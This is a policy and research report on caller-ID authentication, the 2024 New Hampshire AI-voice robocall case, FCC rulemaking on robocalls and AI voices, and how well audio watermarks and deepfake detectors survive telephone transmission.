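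Companies and trade groups disagree about how much money a mandate would divert. TelcoBridges, which sells the gateway devices that some companies would need, said they cost between $1,000 and $40,000 each, and TransNexus said they start at about $7,000. USTelecom told the FCC that at least one member might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. At $40,000 each, $200 million would buy 5,000 gateways, so USTelecom's estimate must cover a very large number of switches or a lot of other work. The estimates may all be honest, since a rural company may need only one device, while a national carrier may have to add equipment at nearly every TDM switch it owns.

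These figures weaken the opponents' argument that a mandate would divert money from the move to IP. A cheap method diverts little, and an expensive one gives any company that is free to upgrade a strong reason to do so, which is the outcome all sides say they want. In 2022 NCTA also argued that a mandate would remove companies' incentive to upgrade, but that is plausible only if the methods are cheap. The argument about diverted money is strongest for a company like Verizon, for which the method is expensive and the law blocks the alternative. A waiver could cover such companies without exempting everyone else.

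USTelecom and NCTA warned in 2022 that work on these methods would distract from the move to IP. Almost three years later, a group of banking and lending associations complained that criminals could still use the old networks to place unsigned calls. The opponents' best evidence is that the share of signed calls in TransNexus's data has risen since late 2025 without a mandate, although nobody has shown that new IP connections caused the rise.

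USTelecom and Verizon also asked the FCC to treat a carrier as compliant if it offers IP-based Voice Service, an alternative that an industry working group recommended in 2022. The service would let other companies deliver calls to the carrier over IP even if the carrier kept its TDM equipment. But calls would not move to IP just because a carrier offered the route. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, which favour the service, said that attempts to carry out the working group's recommendations had ended in deadlocked negotiations or refusals to exchange calls over IP.

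### The case for a mandate, and the evidence from use

NTCA argues that the Act doesn't allow an endless exemption, because Congress wrote that the FCC should grant a "delay" that lasts "until" a method is available. USTelecom accepted that the standards are developed, though CTIA did not, so much of the legal dispute is about whether they are "reasonably available". Since 2020 the FCC has taken "reasonably available" to mean that companies can buy the necessary equipment and software. Several vendors sell out-of-band products, so on that reading supporters of a requirement are probably right about the method with several services. TransNexus adds that the FCC has a duty to require authentication on old networks but no power to order a move to IP, and USTelecom agrees that the FCC lacks that power.

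The supporters also complain that the typical NTCA member cannot use its signing equipment for the vast majority of its calls. About 83 per cent of NTCA's members have some IP switching, but many reach the rest of the country through TDM tandems that larger carriers own. But NTCA asked for a mandate to take effect only 18 or 24 months after new rules on IP connections, so that its members would have a real choice. In October 2026, rural carriers were still telling the FCC that they could not bear a disproportionate share of the cost of the move to IP, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

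The deployment evidence does not fully support NTCA's claim that all three methods are available and effective. The FCC inferred that telephone companies had adopted the in-band method partly from a statement that "at least two providers" had demonstrated it, but the footnote names TelcoBridges and TransNexus, which are both vendors. Their successful demonstrations show that the equipment can work, but not that any telephone company relies on it. The FCC had no evidence that the newest method was in use.

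Out-of-band authentication with shared servers has a better record. Wabash Communications, a small carrier, told the FCC in August 2021 that it had used the method for more than a year and that it "works very well". During the 2022 inquiry, TransNexus reported that about 50 of its customers had turned the feature on. Neither report shows whether the published standard works at scale. ATIS had approved the standard only a month before Wabash wrote, so the company must have started with an earlier version. TransNexus's customers used a server the firm had built itself, whereas the standard assumes a network of servers under a common authority. USTelecom called the existing deployments limited and proprietary, which seems fair on this evidence.

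A company gains nothing from publishing tokens that nobody retrieves, so the small number of users does not show that the method is bad. STI-GA's later counts imply that roughly 1,250 companies had authority to sign calls at the end of 2023, of which fifty would be 4 per cent. If all companies carried equal traffic and called one another at random, both ends of a call would belong to the group in 0.16 per cent of calls, or about one in 600. Real traffic is not random, but the calculation supports NTCA's explanation that few companies adopt the methods because nobody requires them to.

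Call placement services can probably handle the volume of requests. TransNexus says it tested one with more requests than all US mobile subscribers would generate and saw no added delay. ZipDX pointed out that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile already support a form of branded calling in which the recipient's phone company fetches details about the caller from a central server before it delivers the call. This is nearly the same operation, so the claim that such lookups are not ready is hard to accept from those carriers. The comparison does not answer the privacy objection, because businesses choose to use branded calling, while a mandate would also send records of private calls to the servers.

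Nobody in the dispute could say how many calls cross TDM links or where those links are. The FCC asked for figures on robocalls that start on or cross non-IP networks, and Teliax and ZipDX proposed a national map of TDM links. Without such a map, a narrower rule may be easier to defend. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance want the FCC to end the extension at least for companies whose TDM switches relay calls between other companies. The Competitive Carriers Association opposes a general mandate but said any rule should focus on intermediate companies and those with no plans to move to IP.

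## What a signed call does and does not say about an AI voice

Even if every signature survived the old switches, the recipient's phone company would learn almost nothing about an AI voice from them. A signature and its attestation cover only the number and the customer, and nobody listens to the call to produce them. A doctor, a clinic's automated receptionist and a thief with a cloned voice can all get the same attestation.

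A call that uses a cloned voice can therefore correctly carry an A-level attestation. A fraudster who rents a number in his own name qualifies for one before anything is said on the call. The industry standard defines the customer as whoever has the direct relationship with the signing company, so the customer may be a calling business rather than the person behind the message.

### The New Hampshire robocall

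On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican appeals to Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and urged listeners to save their votes for November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the call in about two days. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes his preparations, based on emails, subpoenaed records and an interview with him. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 the magician had made two versions with ElevenLabs' voice generator and sent them back. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

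Kramer also needed a number to display, and he wanted one from New Hampshire because he thought people there would be more likely to answer it. He used the personal mobile number of a treasurer he had found in federal campaign filings. The treasurer's group was urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. The caller ID showed the name of the treasurer's spouse, because the account was in that name. Neither the treasurer nor the spouse knew about the calls.

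Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to place the calls. Voice Broadcasting used equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life sent calls on to Lingo Telecom, a telephone company. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. By 7:12 p.m., Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

Lingo put 3,978 of the calls on the network and signed every one with an A. It had not supplied the treasurer's number and never checked whether Life was allowed to use it. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo relied on a one-page, tick-box form from July 2021, on which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls with an A by accident. Five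 weeks later it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life.

The FCC's *Order* (2024), which settled the case, lists two other reasons that Lingo gave for its decision. Lingo had researched Life in the past and had 16 years of experience with its traffic. Those were decent grounds for believing that Life was a real business, but they had no bearing on who owned the treasurer's number. The A was wrong only because of that number. If Kramer had displayed a number that Lingo had assigned to Life, the same fake Biden voice could have arrived with a correct A.

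The FCC argued that the false A made other companies less likely to block the calls or label them as suspicious, but it did not estimate how many more calls got through. The full number of false signatures is also unclear. Shortly before the FCC published its penalty notice, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life showing the treasurer's number, more than the total Life had reported. The FCC had no time to check this, so it left the extra calls out of its calculation.

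### How investigators found the caller

The treasurer complained to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning. USTelecom runs the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls back through the companies that carried them. By 31 January, the group had identified Lingo as an originating provider. Lingo named Life as its customer, Life named Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. Life's records included emails with Kramer's instructions, the recording and the number to display. Kramer then admitted he was responsible.

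The FCC does not explain how much the signatures helped. Lingo's certificate would have identified Lingo even though the A-level attestation was false. Once investigators had found Lingo, they could have followed the remaining customer records, emails and payment even if the call had been unsigned. It also helped that everyone involved was a US business or resident who responded to investigators, at least at first. A foreign scammer who pays for an internet calling service with a stolen card would be much harder to trace.

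On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It told all other US phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. The FCC later proposed a $2 million penalty, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 falsely signed calls it had verified, and settled for $1 million. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Lingo must now obtain independent records of each customer's identity and line of business, and may give A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it supplied itself.

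The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing. Inside Global Tech (2024), a legal blog, notes that the agency did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the law on robocalls and consent. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). But he never appeared in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, so a federal court entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall consent law and two state laws. The court awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred him from making similar calls anywhere in the country.

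### How often signatures mislead

Large sources of robocalls seem to have little trouble getting an A. According to the FCC's May 2026 notice, TransUnion told the agency that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten phone companies TransNexus considered the biggest generators of robocalls had an A. Among the signed calls that reached TransNexus's customers in August 2026, between 62 and 75 per cent had an A, depending on how many of the signatures with no reported attestation were also A's. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods, and one was measured where calls start and the other where they arrive. Still, it gives a phone company no reason to treat an A as a sign that the recipient will want the call.

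The 89.4 per cent figure does not mean that most of those A's were false. Many robocalls are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminders, and a phone company that rents thousands of numbers to a telemarketer may correctly sign all of the telemarketer's calls with an A. The recipient's phone company also cannot tell a correct A on a fraudulent call from a false A like Lingo's, because both calls arrive with the same letter and a valid signature.

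The providers that choose a call's attestation level also have a financial reason to choose a high one. Numeracle, a caller identity company, told the FCC that originating providers earn money from the volume of their traffic, whether or not the calls are honest. ZipDX, a conferencing company, complained that some authorised signers accept any customer who pays.

The FCC still considers the system effective where companies use it properly. In its May notice, which draws on its 2025 triennial report on the technology, the agency says signatures deter spoofing, support tracebacks and supply information to the software that blocks or labels calls. These claims are reasonable, and they can all be true even though an A doesn't mean that the caller is honest. But a phone company that displayed a tick beside every A would encourage its customers to think it does.

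### The checks proposed in 2026

The FCC's current rule is vague. It requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off their networks, including knowing their customers. In April 2026 the agency proposed specific duties to identify new and renewing customers, verify the information, keep it and recheck it later. These duties would make it harder to open a calling account under a false name. Lingo already knew who Life was, however, so they would have done little in New Hampshire unless the checks had also covered Life's own clients.

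The May proposals concern phone companies that accept calls from other phone companies. Before starting or renewing such an arrangement, a company would have to collect and verify details about the business sending it calls, including

- a physical place of business, which could not be a post office box or virtual address
- bank and payment information
- copies of government identification for its leaders, and the names of everyone who owns 10 per cent or more
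- any criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years.

It would also have to monitor the other company's traffic and cut that company off if it was likely to be a source of illegal calls. The current duty covers only a "high volume" of illegal traffic, and the FCC wants to remove that limit.

The best evidence for these checks is that bad traffic seems to be concentrated in a few companies. Twenty-five companies accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls ZipDX analysed, and 45 for 90 per cent. The Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026, and 45 is about 0.4 per cent of that number. Other companies often know which ones carry the bad traffic. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, said that carriers kept carrying traffic from a company called SK Teleco after tracebacks had repeatedly alerted them to its scam calls.

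The FCC also proposed to define A, B and C in its own rules, which would make them easier to enforce. In the Lingo case, it had to argue that breaking an industry standard amounted to a failure to "fully implement" STIR/SHAKEN. Under a related proposal, the company that deals directly with the caller would choose the attestation, even if it only resells another company's service. TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026) calls this perhaps the most consequential change. If it had applied in 2024, Life might well have given Kramer's calls an A itself, since it had already vouched for numbers without checking them. But investigators could then have identified Life directly from the signature.

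Under an October 2025 proposal, a phone company that chose to show on a customer's phone that a call had an A would also have to send the caller's verified identity, which is more useful to the recipient than the letter alone.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to demand more information from companies applying to the database, add ways to identify and remove bad companies, and stop removed companies from returning. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies with a filing in the database, so removal is a severe penalty, provided that the owners cannot file again under another name.

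None of these proposals seems to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The commissioners voted in May only to propose the new rules, despite TransNexus's headline. The upstream checks would take effect at least 12 months after a final version is officially published. An older set of changes to the database rules had been published by January, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026).

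### Identity checks and privacy

Identity checks reduce the privacy of ordinary customers. A phone company that must verify and keep identity documents holds data that thieves can steal and governments can demand. Some people have good reasons not to connect a phone number to their legal name, for instance if they are hiding from a violent partner or talking to a journalist. People without standard documents might have trouble getting a phone.

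The FCC responds that phone companies are the first line of defence, and that its other measures fail when those companies let bad callers in. It acknowledges the privacy risk, and said in May that it did not want to require the collection and sharing of sensitive data "without corresponding safeguards". The protection this offers depends on rules the FCC has yet to write, such as those on how long companies may keep identity documents and who may see them.

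The case for checking phone companies is stronger than for checking everyone who uses a phone. The FCC points out that there are far fewer companies to check. The United States had about 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, compared with fewer than 11,000 companies in the database. Checks on companies would still expose personal details of owners and managers, but those people have chosen to run a business that puts calls on a public network. If ZipDX's figures are roughly right, dealing with a few dozen companies would remove most of the illegal calls without asking the public for anything.

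The National Consumer Law Center also wanted the FCC to put traffic first, arguing for rules that would require every company on a call's route to know its traffic and block calls of unknown legality. This approach needs fewer identity documents, but it gives phone companies more reason to study calling patterns and more chances to block innocent callers.

### US rules on AI voices

A call's signature contains nothing about the voice, so US regulators have dealt with AI voices separately. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Mintz (2024) explained at the time that callers who use an AI voice generally need the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies.

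The ruling would have made little difference to Kramer. His message was a recording, so the Act covered it whatever had produced the voice. The ruling matters more for calls in which software speaks live, because a company could otherwise have argued that such a call was not prerecorded and that a voice indistinguishable from a person's was not artificial. The FCC did not need the ruling to act against Lingo either, because the spoofed number alone made the calls illegal, as the law firm Cooley (2024) noted.

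A consent rule is useful because regulators can enforce it without proving that anyone lied. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) lists their $5.1 million fine among the penalties associated with the TCPA.

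In 2024 the FCC also proposed that AI-generated calls and texts include a disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports that Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal. AARP argued that a disclosure would make people more alert to possible fraud. That seems optimistic, because fraudsters are the callers least likely to disclose that they are using AI.

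Consumer groups also accepted, in comments published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that some calls need no special AI announcement. Their example was a call to someone who has already agreed to artificial-voice calls, in which the synthetic voice does not imitate a particular person or hold a conversation. No final disclosure rule seems to have followed.

### The petition to exempt political calls

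On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule so that political callers could ring mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without asking first, as long as the calls are noncommercial. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed that callers be limited to three calls to a line in 30 days, provide an automated opt-out, keep a do-not-call list, and make no calls that the recipient has to pay for.

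Club for Growth said AI callers would help political groups reach more voters, including in other languages. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a delivery update, which the FCC already exempts. But a person who gets a delivery update has usually ordered something, while a political caller can call any voter. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint from political consultants in a 2020 case, which the FCC cites in its disclosure proposal. The court struck down an exemption for collectors of government-backed debt instead of extending it to political callers, who remained subject to the consent rule.

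Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology accepted that some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but thought an exemption would weaken a major deterrent. EPIC argued that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as harmful as other unwanted calls to them.

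Kramer's calls show how little the proposed conditions would exclude. His message was political and noncommercial, and it invited listeners to press two to avoid future calls. One call to each voter would have been within the limit of three. The false number would still have been illegal, but a consultant who used his own number could have played the same recording without breaking the consent rule. His calls could also have correctly received an A attestation. Prosecutors would then have had to rely on election law, under which a jury acquitted Kramer.

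The FCC took comments until 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections, and the Associated Press reported that the agency could rule later that month. The petition was still pending on 20 October, and the FCC does not seem to have ruled on it before the election or in the month after.

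## AI watermarks and deepfake detectors in telephone audio

A call's signature carries no information about the voice, so evidence that the voice is synthetic has to come from the sound itself. That evidence can be a deliberate watermark or an accidental trace left by the voice generator. A telephone line can in principle carry a watermark, since a fax machine sends a whole page as tones through the same narrow band and some watermarks contain only 16 bits. In practice, a watermark is harder to transmit because fax tones are loud and are the only sound on the line, whereas a watermark has to stay inaudible beneath someone's speech. Telephone equipment also saves capacity by discarding detail that listeners won't miss, which can include the watermark.

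### From the voice generator to the ear

The scammer who cloned the daughter's voice starts with a clean audio file, which might have 44,100 16-bit samples per second, or about 706 kilobits per second. Digital audio can contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so this file can hold every frequency a person can hear.

For a narrowband call, the calling service reduces the audio file to 8,000 samples a second. This removes all sound above 4,000 hertz, and telephone filters usually limit the rest to roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. The words stay clear, although "s" and "f" become hard to tell apart. Any part of a watermark above that range disappears, along with the high-frequency traces that many detectors use.

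A speech codec then compresses the sound for transmission. G.711, the usual codec on landlines, stores 8,000 samples per second at 8 bits each, or 64 kilobits per second. It rounds every sample to one of 256 levels, which are closer together for quiet sounds than for loud ones. The rounding adds a little noise that can obscure a weak watermark, but the shape of the sound wave survives fairly well.

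Mobile codecs remove more of the signal than G.711 does. AMR, which is common on older mobile networks, uses at most 12.2 kilobits per second, less than a fifth of G.711's rate. It fits a simple model of the human vocal tract to each 20 milliseconds of speech and sends the model's settings, along with a rough description of the sound that drives it. The receiving phone rebuilds the speech from this data. The result sounds like the same person saying the same words, but the waveform is different, so a watermark hidden in its fine detail may well be lost.

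Newer mobile networks can carry wideband speech, from about 50 to 7,000 hertz. But a call that crosses a TDM link normally drops back to narrowband G.711, so an old switch can remove part of a watermark as well as the call's signature.

On IP networks, speech travels in packets that typically hold 20 milliseconds of sound each. When a packet goes missing, the phone fills the gap by stretching or repeating the sound around it, and the part of the watermark in that packet is lost. The phone's loudspeaker then adds distortion, and the room adds echo. These affect a detector running on a second phone held up to the first, but not one that checks the audio on the first phone before it is played.

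### Marks in narrowband speech

How well a watermark works in telephone audio depends largely on which frequencies it uses. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hid a complete 64-byte digital signature in ten-second clips. The method slightly changes the relative loudness of neighbouring frequencies and the phase of others (the position of each wave in its cycle). It also adds spare data so that a checker can repair up to 15 wrong bytes.

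The wideband version changes loudness between 2,153 and 7,321 hertz. That band contained only 4.5 per cent of the energy in an 8 kHz telephone recording, while the band from 345 to 3,618 hertz contained 94.4 per cent. The team therefore made a narrowband version and tested both on 72 clips of simulated emergency medical calls. The wideband mark could be verified in 68 of the unaltered clips, but in only 52 after Ogg Vorbis compression. The narrowband mark could be verified in all 72, both unaltered and after each of seven kinds of compression, filtering, resampling or cropping. It lowered speech quality by a quarter of a point on a scale that runs to about 4.6.

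This result shows that telephone speech has room for a mark, but the mark was not tested on a telephone call. The researchers added it after the speech was recorded, in files that could hold frequencies far above the telephone band. None of the seven treatments removed everything above 4,000 hertz, and the phase part of even the narrowband mark extends to 6,460 hertz. The tests with MP3, Opus, AAC and Ogg Vorbis used 96 kilobits per second or more, well above the rates of G.711 and AMR. Packet loss seems less of a problem. On ordinary read speech, the wideband mark could still be verified in 99.1 per cent of clips with 3 per cent of packets missing, and in 96 per cent with 5 per cent missing.

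In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) removed the sound above 4,000 hertz and compared a new design with AudioSeal and WavMark, two leading watermarks that software adds to finished audio. The test used 1,000 recordings of up to ten seconds. The table gives the percentage of watermarked recordings that each detector recognised when its threshold allowed 1 per cent false alarms.

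| Change to the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Sound above 4,000 hertz removed | 100 | 100 | 69.4 |
| Sound below 500 hertz removed | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls, at 32 kilobits per second | 100 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Background noise | 99.9 | 98.3 | 88.5 |
| Room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| One neural codec, worst and best result | 0.9 to 100 | 0.2 to 99.4 | 62.6 to 98.0 |

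Removing the upper frequencies did not weaken the two older watermarks, so narrow bandwidth alone is not the obstacle. Juvela applied the filters, noise and echo one at a time, but a real call would combine several of these changes.

### Re-encoding and noise suppression

The last row of the table covers neural codecs, which learn from recordings how to compress speech into a short series of codes and generate a new sound wave from them. AudioSeal's detection rate fell to between 1 and 2 per cent after four of the six neural codecs, about what false alarms alone would produce. The new design did much better because its training included two neural codecs, but it survived the 4,000-hertz filter and room echo less well than the older marks.

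G.711 and AMR are not neural codecs, so these results don't show how a watermark would fare on an ordinary mobile call. But they suggest that watermarks are at risk in any system that rebuilds speech instead of preserving its waveform. Noise suppression can do something similar, and *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) notes that voice calls and video conferences routinely use it.

Chernin and Fetaya retrained an older watermark on a wider range of distortions, including a neural codec. They measured detection with the F1 score, which falls with missed watermarks and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. On audio passed through a neural codec not used in the retraining, the old watermark scored 0.08 and the retrained one 0.98. With noise-suppression software, the old one scored between 0.07 and 0.37 and the retrained one between 0.91 and 0.99. Both scored above 0.99 after the audio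 was resampled to 8,000 samples a second, which agrees with Juvela's finding about bandwidth.

A detector may also find a mark but fail to read it. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), a newer mark was still detectable in 89.3 per cent of clips after four re-encodings, compared with 11.2 per cent for AudioSeal. But the detector recovered the newer mark's full hidden message from only 24.6 per cent of clips. On a call, a detector could therefore identify a voice as coming from a generator that watermarks its output, but not identify which customer had used it.

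Another approach adds the watermark while the model generates the speech. Many voice models produce a series of codes, called tokens, that a neural codec turns into sound. A secret key can make the model slightly favour some tokens over others, and a detector with the same key can find the pattern. Re-encoding weakens the pattern because it replaces some tokens with similar-sounding ones. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, recorded which tokens tend to replace each other and designed a watermark that treats those tokens alike. After eight re-encodings, their detector still found it in 80.7 per cent of a speech model's answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for an earlier token-based watermark.

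A watermark that survives most phone calls therefore seems feasible. However, the evidence comes from research designs and simulated processing, and the relevant test for fraud is how well the watermarks in commercial voice generators survive a call between two real phones.

### Why a surviving mark may go unread

Even if the watermark in the daughter's cloned voice reaches her mother's phone intact, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AI Transparency Act currently requires the telephone company or the phone's maker to check for it. A lack of computing power probably wouldn't prevent the check. Yang and colleagues verified a ten-second clip in about three milliseconds on one processor core. In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on ordinary iPhones and Android phones during internet calls, though they used it to prove that a live person was speaking.

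A phone would also need the right detector. Detecting marks like the one Lee and colleagues designed requires the company's secret key. A company has good reason not to put that key in every handset, because anyone who extracted it could add the mark to genuine recordings and make them look synthetic. AudioSeal has a similar weakness because its marking software is public. Yang and colleagues used that software to create valid marks on all 30 clips they tried.

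A digital signature inside the sound avoids this problem, because phones would need only the public key to check it. Yang and colleagues' software rejected all of the more than 544,000 attempts to verify clips with the wrong key. However, the mark's position is also public, and the team does not claim that the mark would resist someone determined to damage it. The EU code requires interoperable detectors, but that does not mean phones will have one.

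Even a universal detector would miss voices from generators that add no mark, so the absence of a mark would not prove that a voice was human. Juvela notes that the open release of trained voice models has made cloning accessible to researchers and software engineers, and a company cannot control what people do with a copy on their own computers. If half of all cloned scam calls came from generators that add marks, and 80 per cent of those marks survived the call, a perfect check would identify 40 per cent of the scams. That share would probably fall as scammers switched to generators that add no mark.

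A watermark alone wouldn't prove fraud either, because the voice of the clinic's automated receptionist might carry one too. It would be useful for a phone to announce that a caller claiming to be the patient's daughter has a synthetic voice, but the same announcement on a call from the clinic would tell the patient little.

### Detectors that need no mark

Developers usually train a neural network or another statistical model to distinguish synthetic from recorded speech, using thousands of examples of each. The resulting deepfake detector gives each new clip a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it raises a warning. A lower threshold catches more fakes but flags more real voices. Researchers often report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices flagged.

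*SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for equipment inside a telephone network. Among other things, it measures the balance of energy across frequencies and the faint background noise that a real microphone adds, which synthetic speech can lack. On one set of recordings, the most useful differences between real and synthetic speech were at 8,000 to 11,000 hertz, far above the range of a narrowband call. The detector had an equal error rate of 1.25 per cent on those recordings and 5.05 per cent on another set that the team had passed through simulated G.711. The voices in the two sets also differed, so the telephone channel may not explain the whole gap.

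Even the 5.05 per cent may be optimistic, because the detector had trained on examples from every voice system in the test, and those systems date from 2019. Newer voices can be harder to detect. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 83.7 per cent of the time on voices from models that generate speech token by token. It was tested on web audio that had not passed through a telephone line.

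Codecs and lost packets make real and synthetic speech more alike in the sound features that detectors commonly use. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots these features and reports that the two groups overlap more after transmission. The researchers trained their own detector on 30 combinations of codec and packet loss, and it did better than existing ones across these conditions.

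Microsoft researchers ran the most realistic test, described in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). They had 80 people in different parts of the world role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. The participants chose their own voice generators and improvised around a script. The calls yielded 2,263 segments, about half with synthetic voices, and the researchers used none of them to train the detectors.

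At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the study's preferred detector caught 88.2 per cent of the synthetic voices that participants fed directly into the phone and 76.3 per cent of those played through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on standard research datasets did much worse. Adding recordings sent through real phone calls to the training data usually helped more than adding a larger amount of artificially altered speech, so part of the weakness of earlier detectors was probably their training data.

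Speed is a smaller problem than accuracy. The Microsoft figures are averages of decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, which would leave the mother time to hang up. Banerjee and colleagues' chip classifies a prepared set of measurements in 220 billionths of a second, but it must first collect enough speech. They did not measure how long that takes. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) describes a detector for clips of half a second to two seconds, about the length of a "hi". A single check at the start of a call would not be enough, because a scammer could begin in his own voice and switch to the clone later.

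Researchers have only recently begun to study live calls. Raza classified 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 and found 111 about audio, but none mainly about real-time detection. Raza's keyword search covered security conferences thinly and may have missed some relevant papers. Comparable results from different companies are also scarce. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), the testing firm Podonos has prepared telephone versions of 4,524 clips, using landline, mobile and internet codecs, but has not yet published results.

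Raza also wants detectors that compare a caller with reference recordings of the person the caller claims to be. These would come closer to telling the mother what she needs to know. But a good clone is made to match the real voice, so such detectors would probably work better against crude imitations than against the clone of her daughter's voice.

### How well people recognise synthetic voices

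People are worse than automated detectors at recognising synthetic voices. Müller and Choong ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about clips from 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the synthetic clips, but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial generators such as ElevenLabs. The overall rate was close to the 72.9 per cent found in a similar 2021 study, but the share of real recordings that players identified correctly had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

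Conditions in the game were easier than on a phone call, because players knew that about half the clips were fake, could replay them, and weren't being frightened. But they were judging strangers' voices, whereas a mother knows her daughter's. That familiarity might help her notice a poor clone, or it might make her more likely to believe a good one.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 participants 16 clips of human and AI voices reading scam scripts about bank fraud, tax and prizes. Participants classified only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. They often relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the researchers had also put into the synthetic clips. The exact figure means little with so few participants and only two human readers, who may have sounded stiff. The AI voices were also generic, not clones of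 anyone the participants knew.

Banerjee and colleagues cite a larger study of AI phone calls in which listeners identified the AI callers about 70 per cent of the time. People who often use AI tools did no better. Training people to listen harder may also lead a mother to doubt a daughter who is in real trouble.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even an accurate deepfake detector could give mostly false warnings, because fraudulent calls are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is a scam with a cloned voice, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are scams and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 calls, so only 95 of its 1,094 warnings are right, or about 9 per cent.

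The same calculation works for the results above. The table still uses an assumed rate of 1 scam in 1,000 calls, not an estimate of real traffic.

| Who or what judges the call | Scams caught, of 100 | Honest calls flagged, of 99,900 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Microsoft's detector, voice fed into the phone | 88 | 999 | 8.1% |
| Microsoft's detector, voice played from a loudspeaker | 76 | 999 | 7.1% |
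| SENTRY on simulated G.711 | 95 | 5,045 | 1.8% |
| Players in the 2026 listening game | 71 | 35,864 | 0.2% |

The last row exaggerates what people would do on real calls, because the players were expecting fakes. For the detectors, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few percentage points of detection. If the detector in the example caught every scam, the share of its warnings that were right would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. For half its warnings to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest calls.

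Legitimate uses of AI voices make the problem worse. If 2 per cent of calls came from legitimate automated callers such as the clinic's, the detector would correctly identify 1,900 of those 2,000 calls as AI voices, but only about 3 per cent of all its warnings would then concern scams. A signed watermark that almost never gives a false alarm would avoid flagging human voices, but it would still flag the clinic's calls.

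The detector is still informative. In the original example, a call without a warning has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a scam, and a call with one has about a 1 in 11 chance. A 1 in 11 chance doesn't justify cutting the call off, but it may justify an extra question. A bank's call centre can easily ask one, since its staff already check who is calling. A person who gets several false warnings for every true one may learn to ignore them all.

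Warnings become more reliable if the phone or bank issues them only at suspicious moments, such as when a caller asks for money. If 1 in 20 of those calls were scams, the same detector's warnings would be right 83 per cent of the time. But the phone would have to recognise the request, which means analysing what people say on private calls as well as how they sound.

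## Proving a caller's identity through the audio, without changing the network

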